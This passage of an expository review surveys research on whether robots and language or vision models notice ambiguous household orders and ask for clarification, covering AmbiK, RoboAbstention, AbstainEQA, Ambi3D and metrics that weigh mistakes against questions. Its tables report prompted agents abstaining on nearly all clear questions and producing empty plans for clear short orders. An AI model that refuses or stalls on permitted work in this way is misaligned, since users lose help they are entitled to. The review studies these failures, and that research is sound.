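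The reported numbers also vary between runs. In an additional GPT-3.5 experiment, the researchers tested prompts with and without the earlier steps of the plan. LAP covered 41% of the intent on clear orders either way, compared with 2% in the main results. Removing the earlier steps made little difference to the conformal methods but raised the simple prompt's coverage on preference orders from 37% to 62%, perhaps because less text came before the choice. Given this much variation, small differences in the main table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

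### KnowNo on its own tasks

To find out whether AmbiK was unusually hard, Ivanova and colleagues ran the same methods with GPT-3.5 on the 300 tasks from KnowNo's kitchen test, which have one step and only three or four objects in the scene. KnowNo succeeded in 79% of them and asked for help in 85%, not far from the 87% and 86% that Ren and colleagues had reported for GPT-3.5. LAP succeeded in only 17% and LofreeCP in 14%.

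So KnowNo worked roughly as designed on simple tasks but broke down on longer orders in fuller kitchens. Its success on the simple tasks does not show that it noticed ambiguity. Ivanova and colleagues count 170 of the 300 tasks as ambiguous. KnowNo asked for help in 85% of the 300, or 255 tasks, so at least 85 of its questions were about the 130 clear tasks. The "Certain" or "Uncertain" prompt was even less selective, producing requests for help in 99% of the tasks.

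### What newer models do with the same orders

The four models in this experiment are outdated, so their scores are almost no guide to how a robot on sale today would perform. The best later evidence comes from *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), which used 171 of AmbiK's preference pairs to test small models from three current families: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4. The models had to label each order as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. All the ambiguous household orders came from AmbiK, as did the clear orders paired with them. The unsafe orders and the remaining clear ones came from other collections, and Derner added the infeasible ones.

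Each model answered every order ten times with a short reasoning step and ten times without it. On the 441 household test orders, the most common answer was right 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the setting.

These figures cover all four labels, so they give no score for AmbiK alone, but they do put an upper limit on how many ambiguous orders each model confidently missed. With the reasoning step, GPT-6 Luna wrongly called 5 orders clear in all ten answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 8 orders and Gemma 4 for 11. Without reasoning, the counts rose to 15, 31 and 38. The test included 87 ambiguous orders, so even if all these mistakes were on ambiguous orders, GPT-6 Luna with reasoning was unanimously wrong about at most 6% of them, and Gemma 4 without reasoning about at most 44%.

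Derner's results are only loosely comparable with the older ones, because he told the models that an order might be ambiguous, whereas KnowNo has to detect this from the spread of the model's scores. He also removed pairs he considered unsuitable. Still, current models seem able to recognise most of AmbiK's ambiguous orders when asked to look for ambiguity.

A household robot also has to act on the ambiguity it recognises, but AmbiK's help rate cannot distinguish a robot that missed the other mug from one that noticed it and poured into the glass mug anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) measured recognition and action separately on AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions, some of which have several possible answers. Researchers asked language models whether each question was ambiguous, and separately recorded whether the models asked for clarification, answered directly or said they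 needed more information. The models recognised ambiguity but rarely asked about it.

Derner's results fit this pattern, although they mix ambiguous orders with the other kinds. He gave each decision a loss, such as 5 for carrying out an ambiguous order and 1 for a needless question. When the models simply wrote a plan for the robot, with a question as one of the permitted steps, the average loss was 0.82 per household order. His own method brought it down to 0.28. It combines the ten labels with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the order is, turns them into probabilities, and picks whichever of acting, asking and refusing has the lowest expected loss. If the only doubt is whether an order is clear or ambiguous, and p is the probability that it is clear, the robot acts when

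5 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 5/6

Because of this caution, the robot carried out only 72% of the clear household orders at once, compared with 92% when the models chose in a single word between acting, asking and refusing. The method had an advantage over the plan-writing models because Derner had fitted it to 432 labelled household orders.

### What the design leaves out

AmbiK describes each kitchen as a list of objects, without saying where they are or what the robot can reach. If the glass mug is in the dishwasher, a model can't use that to infer that the user wants the ceramic one. Ivanova and colleagues chose this format to test language models without also testing their vision, and they suggest richer descriptions as future work.

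The lists are also incomplete. One user asks for a cup of black tea in a kitchen whose list includes pans, eggs, salt and tea bags but no cup. A person would assume there is a cup somewhere. LAP gives a score of zero to any step that involves an unlisted object, so it would rule out pouring the tea, which may explain some of its poor results. Derner had to add a sentence to each scene saying that other things named in the order are also present.

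The single right answer also means that coverage on preference orders depends partly on luck when a method names only one action. In the honey example, the user wants the glass container, but neither the scene nor the ambiguous order reveals this, and AmbiK provides no memory of the user. A model that proposes the glass container gets full marks for covering the intent, and one that proposes the plastic container gets none, although neither had any basis for the choice.

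AmbiK also never scores the questions themselves. Every entry includes a suitable question, but the tested methods don't write questions, so the experiment counts any set of two or more options as a request for help. When a user asked the robot to wipe the table with a clean sponge, LofreeCP kept seven options, including picking up the knife block and wiping the table with a glass milk bottle. A set like that for an ambiguous order about mugs would earn the same credit for asking as the question "The ceramic one or the glass one?"

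### Whether preference orders need a question

The main dispute about AmbiK is whether a robot should always ask about orders that depend on the user's preferences. Ivanova and colleagues hold that a good robot does, because people's preferences vary too much to predict. Hyk and Saisubramanian used the same orders to test CLIPR, the system that interviews its user once, and scored whether a model chose the right action without asking when given the order.

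Derner also disagrees with the labels, but for a different reason. He dropped 55 preference pairs because their alternatives were tableware, cookware, containers or tools that differed only in material or size. He argues that a sensible assistant would pick one and act. Before he saw the intended labels, he had written down what he would want a robot to do with the ambiguous order in each of these pairs. He wanted it to act in 45 cases, ask in about nine and decline in one.

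The three positions lead to different verdicts on the same behaviour when a user asks for coffee in "a mug":

| What the robot does | AmbiK's rule on when to ask | CLIPR's test | "Pick one and act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which mug | Right | Not an available answer | Needless |
| Pours into the mug the user prefers | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Pours into the other mug | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

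The robot's history with the user explains some of this disagreement. AmbiK's annotators decided whether an order needed a question by imagining that it came from a stranger. CLIPR interviews the user first, so it can then act on orders that would otherwise require a question. In CLIPR's test, models given no information about the user were right only about half the time. This supports Ivanova and colleagues, since it suggests that models can't predict these preferences without such information.

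Hyk and Saisubramanian replaced AmbiK's answers with the choices of one invented user. They also wrote a list of possible actions for each of the 169 items that had none, including the preferred object and two or three alternatives, and added objects to the scene where necessary. A high score on their version shows that a model can apply known preferences to a list of options, but not that it would have detected the ambiguity in the original instruction.

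Knowing the user doesn't settle Derner's objection, which also applies on the first day. The objection also affects AmbiK's most typical examples. The ceramic and glass mugs, the large and small mixing bowls, and the plastic and glass containers for honey differ only in material or size. By AmbiK's definition, an order is ambiguous only if a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. If most people don't mind which container holds the honey, the order is clear and the robot should fill either one.

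How many preference orders a robot needs to ask about therefore depends on how many people would mind a wrong choice. None of the three groups asked ordinary users about these orders. Ivanova and colleagues relied on three members of their own team, Hyk and Saisubramanian on an invented user, and Derner on his own judgement.

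## Whether the vision-language models of 2026 notice ambiguity

A robot with a camera must see that there are two mugs before it can ask which one the user wants. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, point out that AmbiK cannot test whether a model sees such ambiguity because it has no images. Their own collection has 258 orders about real photographs of homes and offices in Iran, but only 23 are ambiguous. They compared planners on 39 orders, none of them ambiguous, so the comparison could not show whether asking for clarification helped.

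Yeke and colleagues built a much larger test, RoboAbstention, from 1,250 photographs in five robotics datasets. The right response to each of its 6,069 instructions is to abstain, either by asking a question or by explaining the problem.

### Orders that a robot should not carry out

Yeke and colleagues generated the orders automatically:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a vision-language model, lists the objects in a photograph with their colour, material, size, state and position. It also names some objects that would be out of place there.
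2. Fixed rules search the list for problems. Two objects of the same kind allow an ambiguous order, for example, and an open window allows an order to open it.
3. A program fills in one of 171 sentence templates. If the list contains two red bowls, the order may be "pick up the red bowl".

Each tested model received a photograph, an order and a prompt describing it as a robot that could see, grip and move. The prompt told the model to be "concise and action-oriented" and to describe what it would do to complete the task, but didn't mention asking questions. GPT-5.4 Mini then labelled each reply as acting or abstaining. To check these labels, four people judged 200 replies and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-5.4 Mini's labels matched theirs on 97.5% of the replies.

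Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, Llama 4 Maverick on 18.8%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick date from 2025, and the other four from early 2026.

| Why the robot should abstain | Orders | Average of the six models | Lowest and highest model |
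|---|---|---|---|
| The object is not in the scene | 1,250 | 41.3% | 10%, 75% |
| The choice depends on the user's taste | 242 | 25.0% | 5%, 60% |
| The order contradicts itself | 837 | 23.7% | 5%, 36% |
| The robot lacks the necessary sense or ability | 1,067 | 17.9% | 7%, 45% |
| The order leaves out the object or place, as in "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% | 2%, 24% |
| The order assumes something false | 957 | 11.6% | 4%, 29% |
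| The action is physically impossible | 50 | 9.3% | 2%, 26% |
| Several objects fit the description | 420 | 2.6% | 0%, 6% |

The models did worst on orders like the one about the mugs, where several objects fit the description. GPT-5.4 abstained on none of these 420 orders. The overall scores mostly reflect other problems, especially missing objects. Asking the user would help most with orders that are ambiguous, depend on taste or leave something out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained most often on these 1,908 orders, at 19.9%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 18.7%.

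Some of the ambiguous orders may not need a question, because the user might not care which of two red bowls the robot picks up. The orders about taste required objects of the same kind that differed in at least one listed feature. Only 242 photographs produced such an order, while 420 produced an ambiguous one, so in up to 178 photographs the objects may have looked much the same. These photographs can't explain the low score, because even if all the abstentions had come from the other 242, the average there would be only 4.5%. The labels also depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6 having described each photograph correctly, and Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes can carry over into the orders.

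Larger models did no better. GPT-5.4 abstained on 12.9% of the orders, its smaller version Mini on 14.2% and the still smaller Nano on 12.5%. More reasoning generally made the results worse. Mini abstained on 14.8% of orders with low reasoning effort, but only 11.6% with medium and 9.8% with high. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may help a model find a workaround when it should stop. More than half of the fall from low to high effort came from orders that needed a sense or ability the robot lacked. On the 420 ambiguous orders, Mini's abstentions rose from 2 without reasoning to 7 with high effort, still less than 2%.

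Yeke and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 Mini sort GPT-5.4's failures into groups. In the largest group, of 964 cases, the model picked one plausible target without asking, such as the wooden block on the right. In 702 cases it acted as if it had clearly identified an uncertain object, and in 430 it invented an object, such as a red card beside a box. In another 110 it treated taste as something visible, for instance by choosing the "ugliest" mug itself. In 287 cases the model planned to search for a missing object and pick it up, which might be sensible at home if the object was just outside the photograph.

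### What a different prompt changed

A model that picks the block on the right may not have noticed the others, or it may have noticed them and assumed it was supposed to act. To see whether the prompt made a difference, Yeke and colleagues tested two models on 1,000 of the orders with new instructions. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that abstaining was a valid response and listed when to do it. In another, they gave an example of each of the eight problems, and in a third they did both.

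| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Rules for abstaining | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Rules and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The low scores in the main test are therefore poor evidence that these models cannot detect ambiguity. The original prompt made them more likely to act, and a few paragraphs of instructions reversed that tendency. A manufacturer could add such instructions without retraining the model.

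The high scores don't show that the models can detect ambiguity either, because a robot that always abstained would score 100%. RoboAbstention contains no clear orders, and neither the main results nor the appendix measures needless abstention. Yeke and colleagues used only one clear order, an example in two of the prompts in which the robot should pick up the only blue sponge. The judge also recorded only whether a model abstained, not whether its reason was right, so a model shown three mugs would get credit for replying that it could see no mug.

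The rules gave the models a lot of help, since they covered the same eight problems as the test. Even the prompt with examples said in general terms that the robot might abstain, so the experiment can't show what examples would do without that permission. With the rules, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate ranged from 50% to 97% in most categories, which is some evidence that it was not simply refusing everything. But these differences could reflect how suspicious an order sounds rather than what the model saw in the photograph.

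### Abstaining from clear questions

In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for both kinds of error, using questions about a home instead of orders. They first had 50 people watch videos of indoor scenes and write 500 questions for a robot. The videos did not contain enough information to answer 32.4% of the questions.

The AbstainEQA test has 1,636 questions that a robot should not answer and 1,636 clear ones. "What is on the white cabinet?" is unclear if there are several white cabinets. Other questions depend on taste, assume something false, require the robot to open or move something, or need information missing from the video. As in RoboAbstention, asking for clarification counts as abstaining.

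The six models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained from 42.79% of the unclear questions, while people abstained from 91.17%. When several objects fitted the description, people abstained 88.55% of the time and no model did so more than 10.62% of the time. GPT-5 abstained 3.66% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. People did less well on questions of taste, abstaining from 75.23% of them, while the best model abstained from 15.12%.

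Wu and colleagues then changed the prompt, as Yeke and colleagues later did. Wu's team tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from 2025, and an agent that explores a home before answering. The new prompts included either a short hint that a question might require abstention or a longer version that listed the five reasons and when each applied. The rates below for clear questions are calculated from the reported precision (the share of abstentions that were justified) and the equal numbers of clear and unclear questions.

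| Agent and prompt | Abstained from unclear questions | Abstained from clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original prompt | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, short hint | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed rules | 62% | 41% |
| Exploring agent, original prompt | 27% | 21% |
| Exploring agent, short hint | 82% | 65% |
| Exploring agent, detailed rules | 99% | 100% |

The prompts made the agents abstain more often on both clear and unclear questions. With the short hint, Qwen's abstention rate rose by 47 percentage points for unclear questions and by 49 for clear ones, so it became no better at telling them apart. With the detailed rules, the exploring agent abstained on nearly every question, which would have earned it 99% on a test with only unclear questions but would make it useless in a home.

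If 32.4% of real questions are unclear, as in the survey, Qwen with the short hint would abstain on about 64 of every 100 questions, with about 25 abstentions justified and 39 needless. With the original prompt, it would abstain on about 15, with 9 abstentions justified and 6 needless, but it would also answer 23 unclear questions.

Stronger models can be much more selective, so the prompted models in RoboAbstention were not necessarily as indiscriminate. In another comparison by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained from 44% of the unclear questions and only about 4% of the clear ones. When it abstained, the question was usually unclear, but it still answered more than half of the unclear questions. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini with the prompts that raised their scores so much.

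More reasoning also seems to affect how willing a model is to answer, not just what it notices. The largest Qwen3-VL model that Wu and colleagues tested abstained from 31% of unclear questions without extended reasoning and 22% with it. Its needless abstentions also fell, from about 4% to 2% of clear questions, which suggests that the extra reasoning made it more willing to answer in general. This may also be why GPT-5.4 Mini abstained less from RoboAbstention's orders.

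The best evidence on newer models comes from Derner, who tested small models from late 2026. They correctly labelled most of AmbiK's ambiguous orders when he gave them "ambiguous" as a possible label. But they received only written descriptions of the kitchens, so his results don't show whether they would detect a second mug in a photograph.

### Training on the wrong clues

Training seemed to solve needless abstention. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples from AbstainEQA, it abstained on 83% of the unclear questions, and 89% of its abstentions were justified.

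But the model hardly needed the images of the home, since it did almost as well when Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones. A version trained only on the text of the questions abstained from 86% of the unclear ones, and 87% of its abstentions were justified. A simple statistical classifier that counted words matched it. Questions beginning with "who", for example, were usually ones the robot should not answer.

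A robot that learned such clues would fail with the mugs, because the instruction "Pour the coffee into a mug" is the same whether there is one mug on the counter or two. Wu and colleagues found that their trained models gave identical answers to the same question in different scenes, although only some of the scenes contained the information needed to answer it. Testing whether a model uses the scene requires changing the scene while keeping the wording the same, but AmbiK's pairs change the wording and keep the scene the same.

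### Counting the same object twice

In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether an order was clear. Their test, Ambi3D, has 22,081 orders about 703 scanned indoor scenes, and 47.5% of the orders are clear. Some of the clear ones are deliberately tricky, such as an order about "the chair by the window" in a room with several chairs. Three people labelled each order as clear or ambiguous, and Ding and colleagues kept only the orders on which all three agreed, so the test leaves out the borderline cases that a household robot would also meet.

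The ten existing models in the comparison date from 2023 to 2025. Six work from three-dimensional scans and four from video. All of them received the definition of ambiguity, so they were explicitly allowed to call an order ambiguous, yet their accuracy ranged from 48% to 64%. A model that called every order ambiguous would have scored 52.5%.

Most of the models leaned heavily towards judging orders either clear or ambiguous. LLaVA-NeXT-Video recognised 98% of the clear orders but only 3% of those made ambiguous by the presence of several objects of the same kind. LLaVA-Video recognised 90% of these ambiguous orders but only 21% of the clear ones. If told to pour a drink into the mug, the first model would usually choose one without asking even if there were several, while the second would usually ask which mug even if there were only one. A prompt that encourages action does not fully explain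 these models' errors.

Part of the difficulty is working out how many objects there are. If a robot sees a mug from the door and again from the sink, it has to recognise that this is one mug and not two. Ding and colleagues designed a system called AmbiVer to do this:

1. It identifies the object that the order refers to.
2. An object detector looks for that object in about 100 frames of a video.
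3. The system traces a line from the camera through each detection. If lines from different positions nearly meet, and the detections are similar in size, it treats them as views of the same object.
4. It keeps up to six objects, chooses the best picture of each and adds a map of the room from above.
5. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, uses this evidence to decide whether the order is ambiguous, and can suggest a question.

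AmbiVer's accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 56.8% for a Qwen3-VL model given the video directly. Without the third step, AmbiVer's accuracy fell to 58.6% because it counted several views of one object as several objects. Without any images, its accuracy was 54.0%, so its answers depended on the images, unlike those of the trained models in AbstainEQA.

AmbiVer was the most accurate system overall, but it beat the best existing model by only two percentage points. It called about a third of the clear orders ambiguous and missed almost half of the cases with several objects of the same kind. After fine-tuning on Ambi3D's examples, the existing models scored between 77% and 83% on a separate set of test scenes, where AmbiVer scored 85%. The fine-tuned models may also have learned clues from the wording, since a language model wrote many of the ambiguous orders while people wrote the tricky clear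 ones.

### Measuring how a robot divides its attention

A robot could also detect ambiguity from its own processing, without having to describe it in words. Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, did this for a model that controls a robot arm directly. Their system first reduces an order such as "pick up the green mug" to a short goal, then compares that goal with each object it has located. The comparison produces attention weights α, which add up to one and show how strongly the goal matches each object. The system measures how spread out they are:

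H = −Σ αᵢ × log αᵢ

If two mugs match equally well, each has a weight of 0.5 and H is 0.69. If the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, H is 0.20. When H is above a chosen threshold, the robot asks for clarification instead of moving. To make the weights meaningful, training matches each goal in a demonstration with the object nearest the gripper when that part of the task ended.

The test has 2,400 orders in simulated scenes with objects such as blocks, mugs, bottles and fruit. Half of the orders are clear, like "pick up the blue block". For the other half, Darabi and Trivedi removed descriptive words until each order matched at least two objects. A clear order counts as a success only if the robot picks up the right object without asking.

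| System | Asked about ambiguous orders | Succeeded on clear orders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, the basic arm controller | 9% | 74% |
| ProGAL-VLA without the matching in training | 42% | 82% |
| ProGAL-VLA | 81% | 89% |

With ProGAL-VLA, the robot asked about ambiguous orders much more often and also succeeded more often on clear ones. It asked needlessly about at most 11% of the clear orders. So, unlike the prompts that Wu and colleagues tried, this method helped the robot tell clear orders from ambiguous ones.

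OpenVLA is a weak baseline because it dates from 2024 and has no built-in way to detect ambiguity. Darabi and Trivedi also trained their system on the same kind of simple scene used in the test, and they acknowledge that the test covers only differences between objects in features such as colour and size. A divided match also doesn't show whether the choice matters to the user, so the robot would ask even about two identical blue mugs.

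### Short orders that are still clear

People often leave out details without making an order ambiguous. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots can cope with this. They took detailed household orders and removed words that a person would not need, so that "heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread". Three annotators had to agree that the meaning was unchanged and that the shorter order was still clear in that home. This produced 1,303 pairs of detailed and shortened orders in a household simulator.

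A robot that understood the task should do equally well with both versions. The four vision-language models that Qu and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or 2025, did not:

| Model | Success, full order | Success, short order | Empty plans, full order | Empty plans, short order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.5% | 10.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 28.4% | 10.7% | 18.0% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 39.3% |
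| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% | 29.9% | 15.4% | 21.6% |

In RoboAbstention, models readily planned actions for orders they should have questioned, whereas models here more often produced no plan for orders a person would carry out without asking. An empty plan is worse than a needless question because the user learns nothing about what went wrong.

The largest Qwen2.5-VL model succeeded about a third less often with short orders than with full ones, a larger relative drop than in the smaller models. The smallest model succeeded in only 1.9% of the tasks with full orders, so its success rate could not fall much. On a real robot arm, the success rate over 270 trials fell from 77.8% with full orders to 45.9% with short ones.

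Some of the shortened orders may have lost necessary details. In a separate experiment with the arm, "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" became "put the earphones on the table", and success fell from five trials in ten to one. The short version omits how many earphones to move and where to find them. Another order, to put a cooked tomato "on the counter by the sink", was shortened to "by the sink". A robot could follow the short order by putting the tomato elsewhere near the sink and still fail if the test required the counter.

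Qu and colleagues also tried a prompt meant to make the robot rely less on extra detail. They told Qwen2.5-VL-72B to focus on the object and its desired final state, assume nothing the order did not specify, and ignore unnecessary information. The share of successes lost with short orders fell from 34.7% to 11.3%. However, success with the full orders also fell, from 43.5% to 40.0%, because the details the robot now ignored had sometimes been useful. Qu and colleagues did not try this prompt on ambiguous orders, where "assume nothing" might lead a robot to ask about the mug or to produce no plan at all.

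## How accuracy and the cost of asking are measured

How researchers count a robot's mistakes and questions affects whether they judge a new prompt, threshold or training method to be an improvement. A robot that always asks which mug to use scores very well if they count only wrong mugs, but very badly if they count only interruptions.

### Measures of accuracy

The success rate is the simplest measure:

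success rate = tasks completed as the user intended / all tasks

Success rate counts all failures equally, however serious. It also does not measure how the robot succeeded, so a robot can raise its success rate by asking more questions, as long as the user answers them correctly.

Tests of planners often score the proposed action instead of a completed task. For AmbiK, Ivanova and colleagues measure intent coverage:

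intent coverage = intended keywords found in the options the robot keeps / all intended keywords

If the keywords are "coffee" and "ceramic" and the model proposes pouring the coffee into the glass mug, the proposal scores 50% on intent coverage but counts as a failure in the success rate. Intent coverage has no penalty for extra options, so a robot that kept every object in the kitchen as an option would score 100%.

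Set size correctness does penalise extra options. It compares the options the robot keeps, P, with the real alternatives, R:

set size correctness = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|

This measure is the number of options in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, the real alternatives might be a ceramic mug and a glass mug, where the user wants the ceramic one and "ceramic" is the only keyword.

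| Options the robot keeps | Intent coverage | Set size correctness | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic mug | 100% | 50% | No |
| Glass mug | 0% | 50% | No |
| Both mugs | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Both mugs, a bowl and a sponge | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| A bowl and a sponge | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Set size correctness depends on the set's contents as well as its size. The bowl and the sponge, for example, make a set of the right size but score zero. A robot can score 50% whether it pours correctly, pours wrongly or asks a slightly silly question. Ivanova and colleagues calculate the measure only for preference orders with a choice between objects, because they can clearly list the real alternatives for those orders.

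Ambiguity differentiation compares the two orders in an AmbiK pair:

ambiguity differentiation = 1 if the set for the ambiguous order is larger than the set for the clear order, and 0 otherwise

The average over all pairs measures how often the robot treats the two orders differently. However, a robot that keeps two options for the clear order and three for the ambiguous one gets full credit, even though it asks a needless question about the clear order. The definition also requires the clear order's set to contain at least one option, and KnowNo's reported scores with GPT-3.5 seem inconsistent with that requirement.

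Hyk and Saisubramanian use preference-aligned accuracy to test CLIPR, their system that interviews the user once:

preference-aligned accuracy = choices that fit both the request and the user's preference / all choices

Suppose a user asks for a drink with her sandwich and prefers cold drinks. Hot coffee fits the request but not the preference, while a biscuit fits neither. This measure counts each as one error, although most people would mind the biscuit more. It also can't reward a robot for asking when unsure, because the model has to choose an action every time.

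### Measures of the cost of asking

The help rate is the share of orders for which the robot asks a question. An order that needs one question counts the same as an order that needs six.

Ivanova and colleagues also measure whether the robot asks about the right orders. Their correct help rate is

correct help rate = (preference orders with a question + other orders without one) / all orders

The "other orders" are clear ones and those that common sense or safety can settle. The measure covers only the decision whether to ask, so a robot that rightly asks nothing about a clear order but then carries it out wrongly still gets full credit for that order.

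An overall average can be misleading if one type of order is more common than the others. Only 420 of AmbiK's 2,000 orders depend on a preference, so a robot that never asked would have a correct help rate of 79% overall, while one that always asked would have 21%. Ivanova and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting each type separately. They also say that a method scoring 48% can be preferable to one that scores 100% on some types of order only because it never asks.

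Prediction set size is the average number of options the robot keeps. A larger set makes the question longer, since five mugs take longer to read out than two. Set size is a poor guide to how often the robot asks, as KnowNo's results showed.

The number of questions per task includes follow-up questions, which the help rate leaves out. But it counts every question equally, however much effort the answer takes. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish between asking a person to label an example, demonstrate a task or say which features matter. Showing a robot how to load a dishwasher takes much longer than answering yes or no.

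For systems that keep learning from their user, Hyk and Saisubramanian calculate an efficiency score:

E = A × N / C

The score is A × N / C, where A is accuracy, N is the number of actions the system chose and C is the number of calls to the language model. A system that chose 300 actions with 80% accuracy and made 100 calls would score 0.8 × 300 / 100 = 2.4. With 1,200 calls, it would score 0.2. Hyk and Saisubramanian rescale the results so that CLIPR scores 1.00. On that scale, CIPHER, the method that learns from corrections, scores between 0.03 and 0.08.

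The stated reason for the score is that queries to the user and to the model both have a cost, but C includes only calls to the model. A question to the user affects the score only through the calls the system makes to write it and process the answer. Waking the user at night therefore counts for no more than a few internal checks. CLIPR also relies on the user's judgment of each action to notice a drop in accuracy, but the score leaves out these judgments, which number 300 over 300 orders.

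Users can rate their own effort and frustration, as participants in the KitchenAmbig study did after the first conversation and again after any later clarification. These ratings can reflect problems that a count misses, such as a confusing or badly timed question. But ratings from one session don't measure how users would feel about the same question after hearing it many times. Ratings and success rates also have different units, so researchers can't subtract one from the other.

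### Ten orders and four robots

Suppose a user gives ten orders. Four depend on her preferences, four need only common sense, and two are clear. Every robot handles the common-sense and clear orders correctly, whether or not it asks about them, and the user answers every question correctly.

Four robots receive the same ten orders, which involve four user preferences. The first robot asks about every order. The second never asks and guesses two of the preferences correctly. The third asks only about the preferences. The fourth interviewed the user when it arrived and now gets three of the preferences right without asking. Its interview had 15 questions and covers 300 orders, which averages half a question per ten orders.

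| Robot | Successes | Questions | Correct help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| Never asks | 8 | 0 | 60% |
| Asks only about preferences | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| Uses an earlier interview | 9 | 0.5 | 60% |

The robot that always asks has a higher success rate but a lower correct help rate than the one that never asks. The robot that knows its user and the one that guesses have the same correct help rate, because neither asks about any of the ten orders.

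The correct help rate also varies with the mix of orders. If eight of the ten depended on preferences, the robot that always asks would score 80% and the one that never asks would score 20%. Their ranking would reverse even though neither robot behaved differently.

A combined score puts a price on each question:

score = successes − p × questions

Here p is the penalty for each question, measured in successful orders. When p is 0.1, the user would accept ten questions to avoid one mistake.

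| Robot | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.3 | Score at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Never asks | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Asks only about preferences | 9.6 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Uses an earlier interview | 8.95 | 8.85 | 8.7 |

Always asking beats never asking when 10 − 10p is more than 8, so the penalty per question, p, must be below 0.2. Asking only about preferences beats never asking up to a penalty of 0.5, because that is the value of an answer when a guess would be right half the time. The robot with the interview scores higher than the one that asks about preferences once the penalty exceeds about 0.29.

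These deductions for asking assume that each mistake loses one point. If a mistake lost five points, always asking would score higher than never asking as long as each question lost less than one point. The same rate of asking could therefore be too high for questions about mugs but right for questions about allergies, where mistakes are more serious. When researchers publish only a success rate and a help rate, readers have to decide for themselves how much to deduct for each question. This is reasonable if households differ, but readers can't tell from either rate alone which robot is better.

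### What people thought of a robot's questions

User studies could help to decide how heavily to penalise a robot for asking, because they show what people like and dislike about being asked. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple pictures made from paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. People arranged two shapes and told Simon whether the shapes made a house. Simon could then ask them to swap one shape for another.

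Each person taught Simon in four ways:

- Simon never asked anything.
- Simon asked after every example.
- Simon asked only when the last example had taught it nothing, or when few useful examples remained.
- Simon asked only when the person invited questions.

When the robot, Simon, asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the concept completely. When it could ask, it learned more accurately and from fewer examples, and people enjoyed teaching it more. When it asked constantly, some people said teaching was easy because they didn't have to think, while others felt bombarded or said they had little part in the lesson. People also felt significantly less in control with constant questions than in the other versions.

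When participants had to choose between the last two versions, two thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves. This gave them control, but some forgot to invite any. It would also be awkward for household orders, because a user who has forgotten the second mug has no reason to ask whether the robot has a question.

People were free to ignore Simon's questions. They responded to a larger share of them when Simon asked constantly than when it asked less, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One likely reason is that more of its questions in the other two versions were useless. Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so it sometimes had to request an arrangement it could learn nothing from before it could request a useful one. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that such questions may also have made people less willing to answer the useful ones. If so, needless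 questions do more than take up people's time, and none of the usual measures includes this effect.

The comparison has weaknesses. Everyone began with the version that asked no questions, so later versions may have benefited from practice. Each version was also paired with a particular concept, and some participants judged a version's ease by how natural its concept seemed. More importantly, the participants had come to teach, and someone who wants a coffee may be less patient with questions than someone who has set aside time for a lesson.

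### The same questions at different times

In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied questions asked during a household chore. They begin with the example of a robot that serves coffee in the wrong mug because it doesn't know which one is the user's. Their system lets a robot see through the user's smart glasses, notice when she is using a mug and ask about it then, so it knows the answer the next time it serves coffee.

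Eighteen people tidied three boxes of five objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. In one round, they decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and in a third it asked after they had finished. The robot looked for the same information in both rounds with questions and could ask at most three about each object. Participants then rated the burden on scales from 1 to 7.

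| Rating (higher means more burden) | User decides what to say | Questions afterwards | Questions during the chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall what they had been doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

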